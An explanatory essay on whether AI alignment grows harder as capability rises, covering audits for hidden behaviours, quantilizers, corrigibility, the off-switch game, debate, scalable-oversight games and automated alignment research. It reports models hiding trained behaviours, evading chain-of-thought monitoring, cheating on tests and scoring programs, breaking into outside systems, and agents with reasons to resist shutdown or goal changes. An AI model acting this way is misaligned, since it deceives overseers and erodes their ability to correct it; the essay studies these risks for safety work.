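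*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) and the Hot Mess study (Hägele et al.) measure different things, so their findings don't contradict each other. *Utility Engineering* averaged over repeated choices and treated the remaining variation as part of the utility model. An AI that chooses x over y seven times in ten can fit that model perfectly. The Hot Mess study measured how much of the error on tasks with right answers came from variation between attempts. The same AI could have settled preferences and still make haphazard mistakes. *Utility Engineering* suggests that capable systems will have increasingly definite values, while the Hot Mess study suggests that their failures will serve no stable goal. Neither study measured what a model tries to achieve over a long task, so they don't show which outcome is more likely.

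### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Audits test more directly whether people can discover what a model has learned in training. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of a model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

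The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary conversation. The most useful tools had a second model write many varied prompts. The best of these tools, which had the audited model continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant, raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Another tool, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the audited model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. These messages may reveal information that the model has learned to withhold as an assistant. With varied prompts, this tool had a success rate of 53.2 per cent.

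Tools that examine a model's internals did less well overall. They helped with some models, but one tool, meant to push the audited model towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools sometimes produced good evidence but didn't help, because the investigator used them too little or failed to tell the useful evidence from the rest.

The tools' success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool exposed the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of the models that had learned it from documents describing it. The tools helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers used the stronger form of training against confession. Nobody knows which of these cases a goal that arose by accident would resemble.

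These results do not show whether audits get harder as models improve, because the main experiments used versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is much less capable than the best models of 2026. The training against confession is meant to imitate a model that can hide its misalignment well, and it did make audits harder. But the investigator was a fairly small model, and a better one might have found more. The planted behaviours were mostly habits or biases, which may be easier or harder to find than a goal that a model pursues over a long period.

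Planting a behaviour can also disturb the rest of the model. Graham and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4.1 that had been trained to write insecure code. When they asked it to describe itself, its 20 answers fell into five incompatible identities. Such a model may be a poor stand-in for one that steadily pursues a hidden goal. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored coherence in some of their other models. Sheshadri and colleagues also mixed in ordinary data for the models they trained on conversations, so those models may be less disturbed.

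### When models reveal less

Audits and tests are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported that signs of this awareness became roughly ten times as common over one experimental training run. A single run does not establish a general trend, and a model that recognises a test might not behave differently.

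Developers have also relied on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

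OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. If both statements are right, alignment improved while becoming harder to verify. However, if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

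A model's control over its own reasoning probably grows with its general ability, but developers can also make reasoning less readable by choosing certain designs. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by Astra's use of *looped Transformers*, a design that passes information through the same internal layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of the work before it writes anything. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

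## Can an agent be made safe without a precise goal?

The claim that more capable agents need more precisely specified goals assumes that an agent maximises one fixed objective. Max_He-Ho makes this assumption by treating a more capable agent as one that is better at maximising its objective. Several proposed designs separate capability from maximising a fixed objective. Some limit how hard the agent optimises. Others let people correct the agent's objective, keep the agent uncertain about it, or judge the agent's actions instead of their results.

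### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer* in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The agent starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by its proxy objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, using the same weights.

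Since the agent only discards actions and rescales the rest, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. This gives a limit on harm:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

The limit holds no matter how inaccurately the proxy measures the harm. If actions drawn from the trusted distribution cause disaster one time in a million and q is 0.001, the agent causes disaster at most one time in a thousand.

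The drawback is lower performance. Suppose the true values of the trusted actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows how well a quantilizer does with a perfect proxy, and with one that has a loophole giving one action in 10,000 an enormous score. As before, the loopholes don't change an action's true value. The last column shows the maximum rate of disasters if one in a million actions drawn from the trusted distribution causes one.

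| q | Average value, perfect proxy | Average value, proxy with loopholes | Limit on disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 0 | 1 in 100 |

With the flawed proxy, performance improves as q shrinks and then collapses, because when q is 0.0001, every action the agent keeps has a loophole. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting a parameter in this way can seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Kwa and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that pick at random among all options above a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back down to the average.

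At a fixed q, however, a quantilizer tolerates errors much better than a maximiser as it gets better at searching. An agent that picks the best of 100,000 options almost always ends up with a loophole. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 picks a loophole about 1 per cent of the time, whether it considers 100,000 options or 100 million.

But people who want better performance have to lower q, which requires a safer trusted distribution. To keep the chance of disaster below one in a thousand, they must know that the chance under the trusted distribution is below one in 100,000 if q is 0.01, and below one in ten million if q is 0.0001. They need to know more precisely how often the trusted distribution leads to rare disasters, even though they no longer need to know the goal so well.

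### Where the guarantee runs out

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they choose repeatedly. If a robot quantilizes separately at each of six steps with a q of 0.1, each action can become ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely. The robot could quantilize over whole plans instead, but there are far more plans than actions. The Alignment Forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for repeated decisions that is not fundamentally harder to run than ordinary optimisation, although it assumes that costs are independent.

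The guarantee also covers only hidden harms. Suppose a human courier occasionally stops to help someone who has fallen in the street. A quantilizer that keeps only the fastest routes will never stop, and its proxy does not measure the loss. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* shows that if a proxy can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only pure imitation has a guarantee. According to the post, this is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task. That is a serious limitation, because people most want highly capable agents for such tasks.

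A quantilizer might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI suggests that it will avoid this if the trusted distribution makes such delegation very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points seem right, but which matters more depends on the job. An agent that quantilizes over an AI researcher's actions could easily train an AI system, because researchers do this routinely, while couriers almost never do.

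Choosing at random is less useful if greater capability adds more bad options. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that explores every state, then picks one at random from those where it observed a high reward, and stays there. If 99 of these states are good and one has a faulty reward signal, the agent goes wrong 1 per cent of the time. But an agent with the same 99 good states that could also find 9,900 ways to tamper with the signal would go wrong about 99 per cent of the time. Weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them avoids this problem, as long as people rarely tamper with the signal.

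### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models more often use the KL penalty, which limits only the average distance from the original model and so can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. If developers allow a KL divergence of 10 bits, the model can spend 1 per cent of its time on an action that the original would take once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts, and behave almost normally otherwise. This is a good strategy if the reward for that action is high enough. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of 1/1,024, so it can make no action more than 1,024 times as likely as it was in the original model.

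Another problem is that the trusted policy is often only a learned imitation of how people behave. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and favours short ones. For any program that matches what the person has done so far, a slightly longer program does the same until some new event occurs, then does whatever earns the most reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two programs.

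If the second program is only 20 bits longer than the first, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward for the rest of its life, even if the person would never have behaved that way, and its total penalty will be only about 20 bits. Developers could prevent this with a tighter limit on the lifetime penalty, but the agent could then do little better than the imitator. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

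An agent has to be fairly clever to find such a strategy, so this safeguard weakens as capability rises. Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure. But they found that the language model Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that an agent trained to stay close to it exploited this, with results that were bad but not catastrophic. A quantilizer would have the same problem if its trusted distribution were a learned imitation of a person. Suppose the person would never carry out a certain harmful plan, but the imitator gave it a one-in-a-million chance. A quantilizer with a q of 0.001 could raise that chance to one in a thousand.

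Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this solves the problem, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, and they had no way to test the proposal. A more capable agent would presumably face unfamiliar situations more often, so people would have to answer more questions or accept that the agent does less.

Milder methods already help a little. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models that generate 75 candidate actions and score them. Choosing an action at random, but favouring high scores, raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8 per cent by 8 or 9 percentage points, though most of the gain disappeared when the choice became too random. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of unusual answers, for which the reward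 model is less reliable. Wang and colleagues point out that optimising less hard does not repair an unreliable reward.

### Correcting the goal along the way

If people can change the goal while the agent is working, the first version does not have to be right for every situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model so that the human checks the world at regular intervals and can give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case this does not help, because before the next check the robot could ruin something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe choice is then to switch the robot off immediately.

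The outlook is better if the robot is efficient, meaning it takes resources from omitted attributes only to spend them on the proxy. The human should choose the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommendation service, revenue and engagement start at 1, while diversity and community health start at 7. Under the service's limits, a small increase in revenue uses a seventh of the resources that the same increase in diversity would. A proxy with only revenue and engagement is therefore a good choice until all four attributes are equal. If the designers check at that point, they can stop the robot before utility starts to fall.

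Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this process improves utility as long as the robot cannot move too far between checks. In their model, a faster, more capable robot can therefore use the same crude proxy as a slow one, but it needs more frequent correction. If it changes the world ten times as quickly, people have to check it ten times as often or slow it down.

The human can do even better if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. The designers could first have it balance revenue against diversity, bringing both to 5, and then balance engagement against community health. This reaches the best possible state with a proxy that never covers more than two attributes at a time. Keeping the omitted attributes unchanged is much harder in practice, because people would need to stop the robot from affecting many things they have not listed.

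All this assumes that the designers can tell what matters most at each check and that the robot does not stop them from changing its goal. The second assumption is a problem for an ordinary maximiser. Suppose a parcel robot's goal is to reach green doors, and it expects a return of 9 if people leave that goal alone but 0 if they change it. That goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

Nate Soares and colleagues called the opposite disposition *corrigibility* in a 2015 paper. A corrigible agent cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down. One approach they examined is to compensate the agent for changes to its goal. If the parcel robot received 9 whenever people changed its goal, it would have no reason to resist. But it would also have no reason to keep the off switch working or to build one into any robots it made. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals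 they considered had all the properties they wanted.

### Would corrigible agents become more corrigible?

In 2017 Paul Christiano argued more hopefully that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible. Such an agent wants its overseers to be able to correct it, so if it finds a flaw in its own corrigibility, it will tell them or help fix it. He compared this to a broad basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom from many starting points. By contrast, an agent with a fixed goal that is slightly wrong has reason to protect the mistake.

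If Christiano is right, developers only have to get an agent somewhere inside the basin. They would still need to know roughly where its edge is, which nobody has measured for a real system. The basin might also shrink as agents become more capable, or training might push an agent out of it faster than the agent corrects itself.

Some mistakes also don't correct themselves. A robot that accepts correction from whoever holds its remote control will accept it from a thief who steals the remote. An agent that never resists its overseers might still influence what they ask for. It could consider itself perfectly corrigible, and greater capability would make its influence more effective and harder to notice. Christiano's argument is more convincing for flaws that the agent can recognise as flaws than for mistakes about what correction means.

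Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that corrigibility conflicts with what makes an agent good at achieving goals, since an agent that has been switched off usually can't pursue its goal any further. This is a strong objection to adding corrigibility to a maximiser that cares about something else, but a weaker one if being correctable is a large part of what the agent wants, which is the case Christiano had in mind. Whether training can reliably produce such an agent is an empirical question, and a willingness to accept correction in ordinary tests does not settle it.

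### An agent that is unsure what people want

Another approach gives the agent a reason to accept correction by leaving it uncertain about its goal. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a robot are both rewarded according to what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does.

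Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then studied a simple case called the *off-switch game*. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Let U be the plan's value to the person, which the robot does not know. If the person knows U and always decides correctly, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is the value it expects from the better of acting and switching off. Suppose the plan is worth 10 with 80 per cent probability and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 8 on average, because the person allows the plan only if it is good. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

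The advantage of waiting shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 3.2 and the robot should act. The advantage also shrinks as the robot learns. A robot that is 98 per cent sure the plan is good expects 9.4 from acting but 9.29 from waiting if the person decides wrongly just 5 per cent of the time, so it should also act. A more capable robot will probably learn faster and have more reason to doubt people's judgement, so it may defer to them less.

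This is fine if the robot is right. But its *prior*, the set of possible goals it starts with and their probabilities, may leave out what people actually want. Suppose a parcel robot's prior covers only how people weigh speed against cost. It could learn exactly how they weigh the two without learning that they want their crockery intact. When someone tries to stop it from crossing the bumpy yard, it may conclude that the person has made a mistake. In 2018 Ryan Carey constructed examples in which a robot loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because of an error in the reward functions it considers.

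A broader prior helps, but the robot would still need correct assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the robot cannot learn these from behaviour alone. Uncertainty therefore protects people much less against mistakes the robot's designers have not allowed for than against those they have. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback as a way to reduce risk without limiting the agent's capability, since a designer can react to what the agent does and answer its questions. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

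### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Marklund and colleagues call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and *deontological* if it scores actions directly. A parcel robot with a consequentialist objective might earn a reward for each delivery, while one with a deontological objective might earn a reward for each turn that an experienced courier would also make. The second robot gains nothing from an ingenious delivery method that the courier would not use, and Marklund and colleagues' theorem about fixed objectives does not apply to it.

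The drawback is that somebody has to know what a good action looks like. Marklund and colleagues point out that people can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. An agent that only imitates scientists might not find a cure that they would miss, although it could work much faster. People could instead score new actions by whether they approve of them, but a more capable agent can find actions that look good to its judges but aren't. If it searches hard for actions that people approve of, approval becomes another proxy objective.

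Language models fall somewhere between these two kinds. They first learn to imitate human text, and developers then train them further with rewards, some for individual answers and some for completing a task. Optimists about alignment argue that today's models, though already very capable, mostly reason and behave like the people whose writing they learned from, rather than like ruthless maximisers. They think it would take a great deal of further training to change that.

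Pessimists reply that developers are doing more and more of this kind of training, on long tasks where gathering resources and avoiding interruption can improve the score. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, which shows that a model can exploit a scoring rule without being a perfect maximiser. It does not show that a model will always put a high score above everything else.

The optimists are right that a system can know a great deal without pushing any objective to its limit. How precise its goal needs to be therefore depends on how hard it optimises as well as how capable it is. Capability and optimisation may still rise together in practice, because companies want systems that succeed at difficult tasks, and rewarding success is an obvious way to get them.

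### Do these designs also need precise predictions?

Max_He-Ho anticipates some of these proposals and argues that they still require prediction. On this view, corrigibility gives people several attempts at predicting and choosing the right goal, while cooperative inverse reinforcement learning requires them to predict that the agent will eventually settle on the right objective. The post doesn't evaluate either approach in detail.

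This reply is right that nobody should rely on an off switch without a good reason to believe that the agent will leave it alone. But the post's larger argument depends on the claim that the prediction must become more precise as capability rises. That could mean that people need to know more about what the agent wants, or that they need to be more certain of something simple.

For a corrigible agent, the second kind matters most. Suppose a new agent would do ten times as much damage as its predecessor if it resisted correction. To keep the expected damage the same, its developers have to make resistance a tenth as likely, for example one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. They don't need a description of human values ten times as detailed. They also get several chances to improve the agent's other goals, as long as no single mistake is irreversible.

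If an agent is uncertain about its goal, developers need to predict that the possibilities it considers include the true goal and that it will interpret people's behaviour correctly. These predictions can require more detail if a more capable agent reaches situations where new parts of people's preferences matter. If the agent acts quickly, people also need to know that they will notice a problem in time to correct it.

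Becoming more certain that an agent is corrigible may be no easier than learning more about its goals. The question of whether an agent is corrigible is just as simple for a capable agent as for a weak one, but if the capable agent is deceptively aligned, it may pass tests that reliably reveal whether a weak agent is corrigible.

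## Can safety research keep pace with capability?

Even if each generation of AI systems is harder to align than the last, researchers could still align every one if their methods improve fast enough. Some AI companies hope to improve these methods faster by having AI systems do much of the research.

### Using AI systems to align AI systems

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued for this plan in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He thought people might be unable to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, but could aim for an AI system aligned well enough to help them align more capable ones. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also would not need perfect goals or access to the open internet, as long as it sometimes came up with something useful.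 People would then pick out the good ideas, perhaps the best of a million.

Leike also saw a weakness in the plan, because experimental work on alignment is so much like other AI research that a system that speeds up one will probably speed up the other. He expected companies to automate AI research anyway, in which case using AI for alignment would not change the overall pace.

Nobody knows whether the difficulty of alignment or progress on safety will grow faster, so *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* concludes that people should assign a substantial probability to safety progress being too slow. This is a good reason not to be confident in Leike's plan, but not knowing either rate is not evidence that the plan will fail.

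### Two growth rates

Suppose required precision starts at 8, in arbitrary units, and doubles every year as AI systems become more capable. Attainable precision starts at 1. The table shows what happens if attainable precision triples every year, and if it grows by only 50% a year.

| Year | Required | Attainable, tripling | Attainable, growing by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 9 | 2.3 |
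| 4 | 128 | 81 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 512 | 729 | 11.4 |

The requirement becomes 64 times stricter over the six years, whatever the researchers do. If attainable precision triples every year, it still overtakes the requirement shortly after the fifth year. If it grows by only half each year, it falls further behind. So the fact that alignment gets harder does not imply that it is less likely to be solved.

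It could be hard to tell which case we are in, because even with tripling, the shortfall grows from 7 to 47 over the first four years, although the ratio between the two quantities is falling. Those years would also be dangerous, because developers could not confirm that their systems were aligned and might deploy them anyway.

Required precision depends on capability rather than on the date. If developers held capability at its initial level, the required precision would stay at 8, and even the slower researchers would reach it in just over five years.

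### Checking can be easier than producing

Leike's plan requires people to recognise good alignment research that they could not have produced. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is correct.

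Some work is harder to check than to produce. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. He claims that academic research, including alignment research, is nevertheless easier to check than to produce. This seems right for a proof or a piece of code, but it is less clear for a claim that a model will behave well in untested situations.

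When checking is too hard for one person, a second AI system might help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Rewarding each system for winning should train it to expose the other's mistakes. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good but can let two copies of the program play on and see which wins.

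One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges her count for that half. Alice must then split the upper half in the same way, and Bob again picks the part where she is lying. After four splits she is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge needs to check only that claim. For the primes up to a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough.

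Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. A judge with limited time who checks a single answer can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose correct answers have short proofs. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

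The theorem shows that a weak judge can in principle supervise much stronger systems. Irving and colleagues call the theorem only an analogy, because real systems do not play perfectly and human judges make mistakes. Debate works in practice only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say this must be tested for each kind of question.

Later work found cases where this fails. A dishonest debater can build a long, complicated argument that an honest one cannot refute briefly, which is known as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes mixed experimental results. An early study found that debate did not make judges more accurate. Later studies found that it did, and one found that accuracy improved as the debaters got stronger.

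### When the overseer falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, as in chess, so that the Guard's chance of winning is

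p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the Guard's and Houdini's ratings in that game. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. For general capability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general capability.

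| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success | Role that gains more from general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Guard |

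Success generally fell as the gap widened. Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent, though much higher than the other games' rates, is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

These figures already account for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to work. Three steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time all succeed only 51 per cent of the time.

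Both models can become more capable without the gap between them widening. In three of the games, general capability helps the Guard more than Houdini. If those trends continued and the overseer stayed the same distance behind, oversight would get better as both models improved. In Backdoor Code, it would get worse. This gives some support to Leike's plan, since AI overseers can improve along with the systems they oversee, while unaided people can only fall further behind.

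The games are much simpler than real oversight. The models misbehaved because Engels and colleagues told them to, and escaping in a story differs from escaping from a company's computers. The estimates for nested oversight also assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. If a model passes its blind spots on to its successor, the real success rate could be quite different.

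### What automated researchers have achieved

The best evidence so far for Leike's plan is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August. The study covered ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried each one on a small language model for about half an hour.

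A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed, then combined these figures with a geometric mean. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score 20 per cent, but one that closed 50 per cent on the first and nothing on the second would score zero. The AI researchers were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the scoring program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

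The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also helped on a benchmark that the AI researchers had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the automated methods, because the humans could not test or revise their ideas, while the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably benefited from some luck.

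Another experiment came closer to what Leike had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit score used to measure its success.

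All this work depended on already having a good measure of the failure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days. In 48 hours, an AI researcher can do up to 96 half-hour training runs, but only one two-day run.

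Chen and colleagues found cheating by the AI researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. They reported no methods from these attempts. In most of them, the AI researchers resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the program that approved proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final review for cheating, so it could have missed some of its own cheating.

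### Errors that people cannot catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this kind of research could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing it are not trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people often misjudge, such as deciding what a set of test results implies about a future system.

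Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect automated research to be worse:

- Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might save a secret test for deception under the name "scheming_test.py", which would give the test away to the model taking it.
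- Some solutions may depend on arguments that no person can follow.
- AI researchers that share training data and internal parameters are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement counts for less.

The last problem can make a safety assessment far too confident even if every study in it is sound given its assumptions. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 per cent chance of missing a model's deception. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if they share an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and all of them miss the deception when the assumption is wrong, the chance rises to about one in ten.

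Debate may not solve this. Alice's claim about primes breaks down into smaller claims that add up exactly, whereas a safety assessment combines uncertain judgements that depend on one another in ways nobody fully knows. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing debate methods have no good way to combine such judgements.

In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* takes a more optimistic view of early systems with roughly human-level abilities, and proposes many safeguards for catching and correcting their misalignment.

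An episode at OpenAI offers some support to both sides. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests should have predicted but did not. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. The correction worked because the failures were noticeable and did not cause a catastrophe.

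Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how common hidden errors would be. Their argument is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, who studied failures that are easy to measure. Together, the two papers suggest that AI will speed up some parts of alignment research much more than others. If half the work is judgement that people still have to do, and AI does the other half 100 times faster, the whole job goes only about twice as fast.

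### Pauses and safety cases

If safety research falls behind, developers can slow down. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but rolled back this commitment in February 2026.

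Two weeks of research would raise attainable precision by less than 2 per cent at the slower rate in the table above. OpenAI spent much of that time isolating its training systems and monitoring them better, which can limit the damage from a misaligned model even if no one learns more about its goals.

OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training. It built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. So developers can sometimes reduce a known failure while capability rises. The test did not measure whether Astra would avoid a kind of attack that OpenAI had not thought to test.

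Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI said it was keeping its largest run on hold partly to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". A stricter approach would be to require a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so developers could be required to make a safety case before they continue training.

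The finished system does not exist at that point, so developers would have to predict what it will be able to do, whether training might give it a dangerous goal, and whether their safeguards would contain it if so. They could rely mostly on containment and claim to know little about the goal. That argument may work for a system that plainly cannot get past the safeguards, but it becomes less convincing as capability grows. The case for safety then depends more on predicting the system's goal, as Max_He-Ho argued.

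Testing alone can support only limited predictions about how an agent will behave. Developers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent does something catastrophic in fewer than one task in 10,000. The trials would have to resemble real use, and the agent would have to behave the same way whether or not it knew it was being tested.

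Leike's plan also requires developers to estimate the probability that each new AI system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own, because in the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each system helps to assess the next. If the new system will also do alignment research, developers must predict whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the system after it.
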